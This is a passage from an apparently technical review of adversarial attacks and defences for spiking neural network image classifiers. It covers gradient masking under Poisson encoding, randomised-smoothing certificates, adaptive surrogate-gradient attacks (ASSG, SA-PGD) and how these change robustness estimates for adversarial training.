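The attacker's first tool, which Bu and colleagues also used, is to treat the encoder as the identity in the backward pass. The forward pass must still use real spikes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024) attacked a Poisson-encoded CIFAR-10 network with PGD. Its accuracy under attack was 76% when they computed the gradient as if the network received plain pixel values, and 37% when they used real spikes.

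The second tool is expectation over transformation (EOT), which here means averaging the gradient over several encodings of the same image. Averaging n runs divides the noise by √n. As an example, take pixels whose average gradient is a quarter as large as its standard deviation from run to run, and assume that the noise follows a bell curve:

| Runs averaged | Signs correct | Share of the attack's possible effect |
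|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 79% | 57% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

The last column shows correct signs minus wrong signs, as in the earlier example of an inaccurate surrogate. Taking many PGD steps also averages out some noise, because each step draws new spikes.

Averaging over more runs does not correct the error from the identity approximation. Brightening a pixel sometimes turns a 0 into a 1, a large change in the first layer's input. The backward pass computes the network's slope at 0 or at 1 and assumes the slope is constant in between. If it isn't, the average converges to a somewhat wrong gradient. Averaging also doesn't remove errors from the surrogate gradients inside the network.

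### Five steps did no better than one

Bu and colleagues attacked Poisson-encoded and directly encoded VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 with their rate-based gradient, RGA. Both networks ran for 16 timesteps without leak, and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Encoding | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | PGD success | Accuracy left after FGSM | Accuracy left after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 93.0% | 92.4% | 99.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
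| Poisson | 86.7% | 58.0% | 57.1% | 36.4% | 37.2% |

Poisson encoding seems to protect more than a third of the test images. But five steps of PGD succeeded slightly less often than one step of FGSM, which is a classic warning sign of gradient masking. With STBP gradients the gap was wider, at 51.9% for PGD and 55.0% for FGSM. PGD must therefore have missed some adversarial inputs. The likely cause is a noisy gradient, since a step based on one set of spikes can undo a step based on another. When Bu and colleagues computed the gradient over twice as many timesteps, which reduces the noise, FGSM's success rate rose from 58.0% to 60.5%.

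The success rate also doesn't reflect the Poisson network's lower accuracy before any attack, when it misclassified about 630 more of the 10,000 test images than the direct network did. On the other hand, a random network misclassifies some unaltered images on a second run, so the attack did not cause every success.

PGD can reduce accuracy more than FGSM against Poisson encoding. In Mukhoty and colleagues' 2024 experiments, accuracy was 43.7% under FGSM and 37.4% under seven-step PGD. The anomaly is therefore specific to the short attack that Bu and colleagues used, not general to random inputs.

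### What averaging takes away

Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, ran the same networks with one encoding per image and with ten. With ten encodings, the network averaged its outputs and the attacker computed the gradient of that average. PGD took eight steps, and the networks used four timesteps on CIFAR-10. The signed encoding in the last two rows is a less noisy variant of Poisson encoding.

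| Encoding and training | Clean, 1 encoding | PGD, 1 encoding | Clean, 10 encodings | PGD, 10 encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, ordinary | 78.8% | 38.9% | 84.1% | 33.3% |
| Poisson, on FGSM inputs | 75.5% | 49.7% | 79.4% | 44.0% |
| Signed, ordinary | 82.1% | 36.9% | 85.5% | 33.0% |
| Signed, on FGSM inputs | 78.5% | 50.2% | 81.4% | 45.2% |

Averaging raised every network's accuracy on clean images and lowered it under attack. Part of the single-run accuracy under attack was therefore due to masking. A substantial part remained after averaging, whereas directly encoded networks with ordinary training keep almost no accuracy under comparable attacks. However, the attack was short, at eight steps, and averaging over ten runs leaves some noise in the gradient.

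The same paper also reports how shorter time windows affect accuracy under white-box attacks, which Sharmin and colleagues had measured only with black-box attacks. With one encoding per image, accuracy under PGD fell from 38.9% at four timesteps to 30.7% at ten, while clean accuracy rose from 78.8% to 84.2%. This agrees with the original claim, but fewer timesteps also give the attacker a noisier gradient.

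In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) replaced Poisson spikes with Gaussian noise added to the pixels once per image. On CIFAR-10, EOT reduced accuracy under PGD from 37.3% to 28.7% with a noise variance of 0.1, and from 58.9% to 48.9% with a variance of 0.5. The method lost about a fifth of its reported accuracy, although they concluded that it withstands EOT. They did not include Poisson encoding in the EOT comparison.

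Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that the protection comes from noise, not spikes. Under ordinary PGD, the network with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 kept 37.3% accuracy, although its inputs were continuous values, while the Poisson network kept 22.2%. A non-spiking network could train on the same noisy pixels, but the only non-spiking networks they tested had no such noise, and these kept 0.1%.

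The protection shrinks on larger images even without averaging. Under ordinary PGD, Poisson-encoded networks kept 2.7% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, and two networks kept 2.7% and 4.7% on ImageNet. The clean accuracy of the two ImageNet networks was also 16 and 12 points lower than with direct encoding. The statistics of the noise predict weaker protection on larger images, but these datasets also have more classes, which makes every network easier to fool.

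Noise does little to help a network that was not trained with it. In their 2024 paper, Mukhoty and colleagues gave Poisson inputs to a converted VGG-16. With 64 timesteps, it classified only 41.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 18.0% under the strongest attack tested. With 128 timesteps, the figures were 63.1% and 13.9%.

### Ten samples and fifty iterations

The most thorough attack on Poisson encoding so far is by Wang and colleagues, who averaged ten encodings at each of 50 iterations. They attacked adversarially trained 19-layer spiking ResNets with four timesteps. On CIFAR-10, their most successful attack used the HART gradient and fooled the Poisson network, which had a clean accuracy of 71.8%, on 63.6% of images. The network still classified 26% of all test images correctly if that success rate counts only images it classified correctly before the attack,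 or 36% if it counts every image.

A directly encoded network with the same architecture and training had 78.7% clean accuracy, and the best attack on it succeeded 88.4% of the time. By the same two calculations, its accuracy under attack was 9% or 12%. On CIFAR-100, the best attack success rates were 81.2% for Poisson encoding and 93.2% for direct encoding. Poisson encoding was therefore still clearly more robust under an averaging attack, but its clean accuracy was about seven points lower. The comparison somewhat favours Poisson encoding, because the attacks on the direct networks ran for 100 iterations.

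More samples would probably raise the 63.6%, but it is hard to say by how much. Wang and colleagues tried six ways of computing the gradient. Their success rates ranged from 65% to 88% on the direct network with the same optimiser, but only from 57% to 64% on the Poisson network, so something common to all six seems to limit them there. It could be leftover noise, which more samples would reduce, or the identity approximation, which more samples wouldn't fix. The surviving images may also have no adversarial input within the budget. An attacker could narrow this down by doubling the number of samples until success stops rising, as Carlini and colleagues recommend doing with iterations.

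### From noise to a guarantee

Random noise can also provide a mathematical proof of robustness through a method called randomised smoothing. This method creates a new classifier that outputs the class a base network chooses most often for randomly noisy copies of an image. If one class wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image can't change the result, because the original and altered images produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies.

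For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, let p₁ be the probability of the winning class and p₂ that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. The length here is the Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.32.

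Mukhoty and colleagues noticed in 2024 that a Poisson encoder already adds random noise, and used it to prove the first such guarantee for spiking networks. With a single timestep, the argument runs as follows:

1. Brightening a pixel by δ adds a spike in a fraction δ of runs and leaves the input unchanged in the rest.
2. The probability of any class therefore changes by at most δ. If several pixels change, it changes by at most the sum of the changes, ‖δ‖₁.
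3. In the worst case the winning class loses this amount and the runner-up gains it, so the answer stays the same as long as ‖δ‖₁ < (p₁ − p₂)/2.

For T timesteps, they proved a version whose radius is smaller by a factor of T · 3^(T−1), which is 108 at T = 4. Even a unanimous vote then certifies a total change of only 0.5/108, or 1.2/255, which is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by one brightness level.

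Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is large enough. At a radius of 0.45/108, just over one brightness level, Mukhoty and colleagues report these figures for networks with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.5% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 24.5% |
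| SVHN | 41.2% |

Accuracies at smaller radii are higher, up to 72.5% on CIFAR-10, but they have no practical meaning for ordinary 8-bit images, whose values can't change by less than 1/255. The team estimated the votes from 100 runs per image with 99% confidence. At the radius in the table, an image qualifies only if all 100 runs agree.

The factor of 108 is larger than it needs to be. Mukhoty and colleagues suggest that a tighter bound may exist, and their argument for a single timestep gives a tighter bound. Brightening a pixel by δ adds a spike with probability δ at each of T timesteps, so the input changes in at most a fraction Tδ of runs. This reduces the factor from 108 to T, which is 4 here, and the certified accuracies in the table then hold for a total change of 0.11, or 28 brightness levels. But an attack that changes every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 makes a total change of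 96, and the proof does not cover any of the attacks that gave the accuracies above.

Gaussian smoothing of a non-spiking network certifies much larger changes to an image from the same evidence. If 100 out of 100 runs agree, p₁ is at least 0.955 with 99% confidence, and σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.42. One colour value could then change by 108 levels, compared with one level under the published bound for Poisson encoding and 29 under the tighter bound. If the change is spread evenly over a whole CIFAR image, the Gaussian radius allows almost 2/255 per value, and the tighter Poisson bound allows about a hundredth of 1/255. How many images reach these radii depends on how well each network tolerates its noise.

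Wu and colleagues describe Poisson coding and randomised smoothing as conceptually equivalent because both add zero-mean noise. The difference between them matters for guarantees, because the Gaussian noise used in smoothing is equally strong at every brightness, whereas Poisson noise disappears on fully black or fully white pixels, where a single new or missing spike can reveal the attacker's change.

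Both kinds of guarantee apply to the averaged vote, not to a single run. A hundred runs per image would also use up a spiking network's energy savings. Liang, Xu and colleagues avoid repeated runs in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* by adapting certified training, which computes limits on how far a perturbation can move the values in each layer.

### Encodings with less noise

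Since the noise lowers accuracy on clean images, two later methods try to use less of it. The signed rate encoding of Mukhoty and colleagues first subtracts the dataset's average brightness from each pixel. The sign of the result determines whether spikes are +1 or −1, and its absolute value is the probability of a spike at each timestep. A pixel of 0.60 with an average of 0.42 becomes 0.18, which lowers the variance at each timestep from 0.24 to 0.15. A black pixel, which has no noise under Poisson encoding, becomes −0.42 and gains some, so the benefit depends on the images. Two signed encodings of the same CIFAR-10 image differed in 942 of 3,072 values per timestep, compared with 994 for Poisson encoding. On SVHN, the number fell from 1,107 to 830.

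In the earlier table, with one encoding per image, signed encoding raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points and seemed to lower accuracy under PGD by 2 points. With ten encodings, accuracy under PGD was 33.0% for signed encoding and 33.3% for Poisson encoding. Most of the apparent loss in robustness came from noise in the attacker's gradient.

The same paper presents an attack that changes the encoded spikes directly, which requires access to the data after encoding. It changes at most k values per timestep, choosing those with the largest estimated effect on the error. Training on this attack with signed encoding gave the highest average accuracies in the paper, but some of the results are suspicious. On SVHN, the attack with k = 10 raised one network's accuracy from 84.0% on clean images to 92.3%, when it should have lowered it. The attack uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the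 network may have learned to infer the label from them. Under averaged PGD on CIFAR-10, this training gave 45.2% accuracy, no better than training on FGSM inputs.

*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that lets the designer choose the amount of noise. It divides the brightness scale into N equal intervals and, at each timestep, randomly rounds each pixel to one end of its interval, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the pixel's original value. With N = 4, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.75 in 40% of timesteps and 0.5 in the others. N = 1 is Poisson encoding, and a very large N amounts to direct encoding. The variance at each timestep is at most 1/(4N²).

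On CIFAR-10, they tested a VGG-11 trained with the regularised adversarial training of Ding and colleagues:

| Encoding | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.4% | 19.1% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Random rounding | 87.4% | 30.2% | 24.1% | 43.4% |

Random rounding kept an 11-point lead after 50 steps of PGD, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3 points. An undefended VGG-11 with the same encoding scored only 6.4%. Auto-PGD was stronger than ten-step PGD on the direct network but 13 points weaker on the random one, probably because it adjusts its steps according to whether the error has risen, and with random inputs the error can rise or fall by chance. Using only Auto-PGD, normally the better default, would have nearly doubled the random network's apparent robustness.

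## The 2026 re-evaluation with adaptive surrogate gradients

Direct encoding adds no noise for an attacker to average away, so the main obstacle is the surrogate gradient. Most of the attacks described so far use one surrogate curve for all neurons. In a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced the Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG), which gives each neuron its own curve at each timestep and adjusts it during the attack. They attacked adversarially trained networks. Undefended networks with direct encoding already lose almost all their accuracy under simpler attacks.

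### Sharp and flat surrogates

A sharper surrogate curve g, meaning one with a larger α, comes closer to the neuron's real step but leaves neurons further from the threshold with almost no gradient. Wang and colleagues measure this vanishing by the area under the curve between −|x| and |x|, where x is the membrane potential minus the threshold:

G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, from t = −|x| to t = |x|

The area under the curve is 1, so G rises from 0 at the threshold towards 1 far away from it. A value near 1 means almost all of that area lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. For the true derivative of a spike, G is 1 at every distance except zero.

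The same number also measures accuracy. A neuron below its threshold outputs 0, while its smoothed version outputs the area to the left of x. Because the curve is symmetrical, that area is (1 − G)/2. Any change that reduces this error therefore increases the vanishing. For the arctangent surrogate, the trade-off looks like this:

| Distance below threshold | Slope, α = 1 | G, α = 1 | Error, α = 1 | Slope, α = 10 | G, α = 10 | Error, α = 10 |
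|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 3.09 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The sharp curve gives a neuron 0.05 from its threshold about 39 times the weight of one 0.5 away, while the flat curve gives it only 1.6 times as much. Sharp weighting is more realistic for an attacker with a small budget, because a small change can switch only the neurons nearest their thresholds. But backpropagation multiplies these slopes from layer to layer, so some paths shrink more than others, and after many layers the gradient depends on the few paths whose neurons all happen to be near their thresholds. This harms FGSM and PGD, which ignore the gradient's overall size and so would be unaffected if all paths shrank equally.

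Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, had already tried to fit the surrogate to the network under attack. They point out that a trained network runs without its surrogate, so an attacker may not know which one was used in training. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) is a bell curve whose width equals the standard deviation of a layer's membrane potentials. They centre it half a standard deviation above the threshold, because otherwise neurons below the threshold would dominate the gradient.

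However, the spread of the potentials can be a poor guide to their distance from the threshold. Suppose a layer's potentials average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 1. The average neuron is then 4.5 standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve, where the slope is 0.004% of its peak.

### A sharpness for every neuron

ASSG uses the distance itself. Wang and colleagues derive the rule by finding the sharpest surrogate a neuron can have while keeping its average vanishing over the whole attack within a chosen limit A. Let X be the neuron's distance from its threshold, which changes as the attacker alters the image, and let G now stand for the curve with α = 1. The vanishing of a curve with sharpness α is then G(αX).

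1. The slope of G at distance x is 2g(x). A surrogate never rises as the distance grows, so the slope of G never rises either, which makes G concave.
2. Jensen's inequality holds for any concave function: the average of its values is at most its value at the average. The average vanishing is therefore at most G(α · E[X]), where E[X] is the average distance.
3. G increases with distance, so this bound stays within A as long as α · E[X] is no larger than ω, the point at which G reaches A.

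A sharper curve is more accurate, so the attacker takes the largest α that the bound allows:

α = ω / E[X]

For the arctangent, ω = (2/π) · tan(πA/2). With A = 0.87, this gives 3.07, and two neurons at different average distances get these surrogates:

| Average distance | α | Slope at the threshold | Slope at the average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.15 | 3.07 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.032 |

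In both cases, the slope at the average distance is 4% of the peak. If both neurons had the sharper curve, the slope for the more distant neuron would be only 0.008 at its average distance. If both had the flatter curve, the smoothed output of the nearer neuron would be wrong by 0.22 at its average distance instead of 0.065.

The other curves follow the same rule with different constants. At A = 0.87, ω is 2.67 for the sigmoid, 1.51 for the Gaussian, 0.87 for the rectangle and 0.64 for the triangle.

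The proof limits how much the gradient vanishes on average for one neuron. It does not guarantee that the gradient reaching the pixels points in a useful direction, nor does it determine the best value of A, which Wang and colleagues found by testing values from 0.82 to 0.90 and reporting the most successful.

### Running averages

The attacker can't know a neuron's average distance before the attack has finished, so ASSG estimates it along the way. After each iteration, it updates two running averages for every neuron at every timestep:

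M ← 0.9M + 0.1|x|

D ← 0.9D + 0.1 · | |x| − M |

M tracks the distance from the threshold and D tracks how much that distance fluctuates. The sharpness for the next backward pass is

α = ω / (M + 1.5D)

M starts at 1 and D at 0. If a neuron stays at a distance of 0.5, M falls to 0.67 after ten iterations and 0.50 after fifty, so the surrogate takes a few dozen iterations to fit the image.

The term with D makes the surrogate flatter for neurons whose distance varies. If a neuron alternates between distances of 0.1 and 0.9, M is about 0.5 and D about 0.4, and the term reduces α from 6.15 to 2.8. Wang and colleagues added it in case M underestimates the average distance. The bound does not require it, and even with α = 6.15, this neuron's average vanishing would be 0.71, below the limit of 0.87.

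The term still helps in practice. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, the attack succeeded 86.3% of the time without it, 88.4% with the factor of 1.5, and 89.3% with a factor of 3.5. Wang and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The published formula for D may be part of the reason, because it compares M with x instead of |x|. If the code does the same, a neuron that stays 0.5 below its threshold gets a surrogate four times as flat, while one that stays 0.5 above it is unaffected.

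### Adaptive steps with a limit

Even with ASSG, ordinary PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged. Wang and colleagues therefore designed Stable Adaptive PGD (SA-PGD), which borrows from Adam, a standard method for training networks. For each pixel, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient:

m ← 0.5m + 0.5∇

v ← 0.8v + 0.2∇²

The pixel then moves in proportion to m/√v. This ratio is 1, a full step, if the pixel's gradient has the same value at every iteration, but a third if the gradient keeps switching between +1 and −1. PGD would move the pixel by the same amount in both cases, because it uses only the gradient's sign. An inaccurate surrogate is likely to produce many gradients that keep switching, so it makes sense to move those pixels less.

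The ratio can also exceed 1. A pixel whose gradient jumps from almost nothing to a large value gets a step 0.5/√0.2, or about 1.12, times the full size. SA-PGD clips each step to prevent this, and it adjusts the overall step size as Auto-PGD does. A version without the clipping beat Auto-PGD in short attacks but fell behind it in longer ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unstable steps late in the attack. SA-PGD had the highest success rate at every number of iterations they tested.

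### Which images the success rate counts

The main targets were 19-layer spiking ResNets with direct encoding and four timesteps. The budget was 8/255 and each attack ran for 100 iterations.

Wang and colleagues do not define their success rate, but their figures suggest that it covers all test images. On event-camera data, all the success rates and clean accuracies are exact multiples of 0.1 points, which fits a count over 1,000 test images but not a count over only the correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of 88.4% is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 78.7%. If the rate covers all test images, it must include images that the network misclassified before the attack.

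The network's robust accuracy is then 100% minus the success rate, or 11.6%. If the rate covered only correctly classified images, robust accuracy would be 9.1%. Counting all images also supports the higher of the two earlier estimates for Poisson encoding, 36%, compared with 12% for direct encoding.

### Where the gain comes from

These are the accuracies that remained on networks with standard adversarial training:

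| Gradient | CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD | CIFAR-10, SA-PGD | CIFAR-100, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGA | 36.1% | 34.9% | 16.9% |
| Through rate | 33.6% | 33.2% | 17.0% |
| PDSG | 30.7% | 31.2% | 16.0% |
| STBP (training surrogate) | 24.6% | 24.9% | 11.7% |
| HART | 22.8% | 20.5% | 9.2% |
| ASSG | 15.9% | 11.6% | 6.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 75.4% for Auto-PGD with the training surrogate to 88.4% for the new attack. More than half of the accuracy that had survived the older attack therefore did not reflect real robustness. SA-PGD made little difference with the training surrogate but reduced accuracy by another 4.4 points with ASSG. Evidently, a better step method helps only when the gradient is good enough.

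A control experiment separates the effect of adapting the surrogate from that of simply choosing a better one. For each of five curves, Wang and colleagues searched for the best single sharpness and compared it with the adaptive version. Both used SA-PGD, and these were the success rates on the CIFAR-10 network:

| Curve | Best fixed sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 84.0% | 88.4% |
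| Sigmoid | 81.9% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 89.5% |
| Triangle | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| Rectangle | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The training surrogate was a triangle, 2 · max(0, 1 − |x|), and reached 75.1% with SA-PGD. Tuning the triangle's width added 6 points, switching to a tuned arctangent added another 3, and adaptation added the last 4.4. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from a well-chosen fixed curve, which any attacker could have used years earlier.

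The earlier comparison of seven surrogates tested each curve at only one width, which left open how the curves would compare at their best widths. In this experiment, with each of the five curves at its best fixed width, the arctangent was still the most effective on both CIFAR datasets. When the sharpness adapted to each neuron, the curve's shape mattered much less, and the arctangent fell to fourth place.

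The results were similar for other architectures. After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a nine-layer VGG kept 11.8% accuracy under the new attack, and ResNets with 31 and 43 layers kept 12.6% and 8.6%.

### Regularised adversarial training and TRADES

Wang and colleagues also tested two well-known variants of adversarial training.

Regularised adversarial training (RAT), which Ding and colleagues introduced in *SNN-RAT*, adds a penalty that limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, the most that the layer can amplify a change in its input. A change that grew by half at each of 19 layers would end up about 2,200 times as large. According to *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026), SNN-RAT uses Parseval regularisation, which pushes a layer's weights towards a matrix that preserves the length of its input. This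 limits the change in a neuron's input but doesn't limit the change in its output to the same degree, because even a tiny input change can add a whole spike if the neuron is close enough to its threshold.

TRADES divides the training loss into two parts:

loss = error on the original image + β · difference between the predictions for the original and attacked images

The first part keeps the network accurate and the second keeps its predictions stable. The factor β sets the balance between them.

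The next table compares the older attack, Auto-PGD with the training surrogate, with the new one, SA-PGD with ASSG:

| Training and dataset | Clean accuracy | Left by older attack | Left by new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 24.6% | 11.6% |
| RAT, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 33.7% | 20.4% |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 51.9% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
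| RAT, CIFAR-100 | 55.4% | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 15.7% | 10.8% |

TRADES kept its full lead over standard adversarial training under the new attack, about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100. Its benefit therefore looks genuine. RAT's lead on CIFAR-10 shrank from 4.6 points to 2.0, so more than half of it came from gradients that were harder to follow. (Networks whose training also penalises large gradients kept a little more accuracy than TRADES on both datasets.)

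More recent tests by Liu and colleagues also cast doubt on RAT. They attacked directly encoded networks with several surrogates, using both STBP and RGA gradients, and reported the strongest result. The accuracies under PGD were these:

| Network and dataset | Standard, 10 steps | RAT, 10 steps | Standard, 50 steps | RAT, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 17.2% | 19.1% | 14.1% | 13.2% |
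| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | 18.6% | 20.5% | 15.2% | 13.1% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 10.9% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 7.1% |

RAT was ahead after 10 steps and behind after 50 on all three networks. The CIFAR-10 networks in these tests probably had milder adversarial training than those of Wang and colleagues, since their clean accuracies were about 90% rather than about 80%. This may explain why RAT lost its whole lead here but only part of it in Wang and colleagues' tests.

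### Parallel spiking neurons

The largest overestimate of robustness came from a different kind of neuron. A parallel spiking neuron (PSN) calculates its potentials for all timesteps at once:

V = W · X

X holds the neuron's input at each of T timesteps, and W is a T × T matrix of learned weights. The neuron fires at timestep t if its potential, V(t), reaches a learned threshold for that timestep. It never resets, and its potential at each timestep can depend on the inputs at all timesteps, including later ones.

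A PSN network with standard adversarial training had 77.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks gave very different impressions of its robustness:

| Gradient | Success, Auto-PGD | Success, SA-PGD | Accuracy left, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HART | 44.7% | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| PDSG | 69.5% | 69.3% | 30.7% |
| STBP (training surrogate) | 78.5% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| ASSG | 97.3% | 98.6% | 1.4% |

This PSN network has almost no robustness, but it would have appeared the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study if tested only with HART. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 21.1% under attack with HART, 9.4% with the training surrogate and 1.2% with ASSG. HART probably fails on PSNs because it averages each neuron's gradient over all timesteps, which discards the differences between timesteps that W depends on. RGA and the older rate gradient cannot attack a PSN because they require a fixed threshold and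 a reset.

The PSN network lost far more accuracy than networks with ordinary neurons. Under the new attack, a network of integrate-and-fire neurons kept 9.5%, and one of leaky neurons without the factor 1 − λ on their input kept 17.6%. Parallel neurons may not be inherently more fragile, because Wang and colleagues trained the PSN network with a sharp arctangent surrogate gradient (α = 4) and the others with a triangular one. The sharper curve may have produced weaker adversarial inputs during training, so the network may have learned to resist only those.

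The number of timesteps also mattered. A network of ordinary leaky neurons kept 20.3% accuracy with eight timesteps, compared with 11.6% with four. Sharmin and colleagues had reported the opposite for Poisson encoding, where fewer timesteps helped. The extra timesteps may make the network more robust, or they may only make the backward pass longer and less accurate, so that 100 iterations fall further short of the strongest possible attack.

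### Why earlier papers ranked the attacks differently

On the main networks, the purely rate-based attacks and PDSG did worse than plain STBP. This contradicts the papers that introduced them, in which Bu and colleagues found RGA more effective than earlier attacks and Lun and colleagues found the same for PDSG.

Wang and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the length of the attacks. Earlier papers compared success rates after at most about ten iterations of PGD, and an attack can lead then simply because it increases the network's error faster at the start. In their own measurements, STBP and HART at first raised the error more than ASSG did, but they levelled off while ASSG kept improving and overtook them, so a ten-step comparison could have made ASSG look weaker.

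The number of iterations cannot fully explain the difference, though. Hao and colleagues used ten steps on two adversarially trained networks, and RGA was already weaker than STBP on both. Lun and colleagues found the reverse on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, where PGD succeeded 28.2% of the time with STBP, 46.5% with RGA, 59.6% with HART and 62.2% with PDSG. Their rates evidently cover only correctly classified images, so the network's accuracy under attack appeared to be 65% with STBP but 34% with PDSG.

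Different training surrogates could explain this. STBP attacks reuse the surrogate from training, so their strength depends on a function chosen for another purpose. The triangle that Wang and colleagues trained with gives a gradient at distances of up to 1. If Lun and colleagues trained with a narrower curve, their STBP attack would have been weak from the start.

Rate-based attacks can fail much more severely on unfamiliar architectures. Lun and colleagues also attacked a spiking transformer, a network built around attention layers, that classified 84.3% of ImageNet images correctly. With STBP gradients, PGD made the network misclassify 99.9% of those images, but with RGA it succeeded on only 2.8%. An evaluation using RGA alone would have put the network's robust accuracy at 82%, when the true figure is at most 0.1%.

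### Still rising after 1,000 iterations

The accuracies that Wang and colleagues report are still upper limits. With ASSG, the success rates of every attack algorithm they compared kept rising slowly even after 1,000 iterations. A 100-iteration attack on these networks is too short by the doubling test of Carlini and colleagues.

The results also leave out some improvements to the attack that appear elsewhere in the paper. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, accuracy was 11.6% under the main attack, 10.5% with an adaptive triangle, and 10.7% with a larger factor on D. Wang and colleagues did not report a result for the two changes combined.

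Longer attacks are practical. On one A100 graphics processor, 100 iterations of SA-PGD with ASSG took 15.4 seconds for a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 11.3 seconds for STBP, and used 43% more memory. At that speed, attacking the test set of 10,000 images would take about ten minutes with 100 iterations and an hour and 40 minutes with 1,000.

### The consequence for adversarial training

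Adversarial training can make a network robust only to the kind of inputs found by the inner attack, which generates the training inputs.

For spiking networks, the inner attack is usually five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues trained their own targets with five steps of 4/255, so each step could use up half the budget. They found that even 100 iterations with this surrogate miss many adversarial inputs, and they conclude that the usual inner attack severely compromises adversarial training.

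Training against a weak inner attack can also hide a network's adversarial inputs instead of removing them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error on the inputs the attack generates. It could do this by moving neurons outside the range where the surrogate gives a useful gradient, so that the attack no longer finds the adversarial inputs. Athalye and colleagues had seen weak training attacks do similar harm with thermometer encoding.

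Training with ASSG would be slow. At 100 iterations per image, each pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 50 minutes. The 100 passes that Wang and colleagues used would take three and a half days, compared with about four hours at five iterations per image. Running ASSG for only five iterations would probably not work well, because M would still get 59% of its value from its starting point of 1. A trainer could instead store each image's running averages from one pass to the next, but this would require a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues call for better methods but do not train a network on their own attack, so nobody knows how much robustness it would add.

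### Later work in 2026

No published reply to Wang and colleagues seems to have appeared by December 2026, and later papers have not yet adopted their attack. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-PTSD*, changed the attacker's goal instead of the surrogate. Their attack selects one layer and finds the neurons in it that fire more than average. It then searches for an image that increases the classification error and also silences those neurons:

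objective = classification error − difference between the layer's firing rates and the target rates

The attack is named by analogy with abnormal brain activity in post-traumatic stress disorder. With a budget of only 2/255, it succeeded 99.1% of the time on a directly encoded spiking ResNet-18, compared with 88.5% for HART, 74.5% for RGA and 62.9% for PDSG. Jin and colleagues did not compare it with ASSG, so it is unclear which is stronger. An attacker could also combine the two by using ASSG to compute the gradient of this attack's objective.

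*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, from the same year, proposes a defence called Threshold Guarding Optimization. This training method pushes membrane potentials away from the firing threshold so that small changes switch fewer neurons. This could make a network more robust, but it also moves neurons to where a sharp fixed surrogate gives almost no gradient. ASSG, which measures the distance from the threshold, would flatten the surrogates for these neurons.

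Existing attacks already broke the defence in tests by Liu and colleagues. With direct encoding, a VGG-11 trained with the defence kept 0.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten steps of PGD and 0.01% after 50. A WideResNet-16 kept 0.18% after ten steps and 0% after 50.

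## Defences that make gradients sparse

Threshold Guarding Optimization is one of several defences that shrink the gradient an attacker follows. Most of their designers do not see this as masking. They argue that small gradients reflect a stable network:

1. The gradient for the pixels limits how far an attacker can change the network's output. The limit is lower if the gradient is small or covers few pixels.
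2. Training can give a spiking network small or sparse gradients, and some architectures have them without it.
3. Such a network therefore has fewer adversarial inputs.

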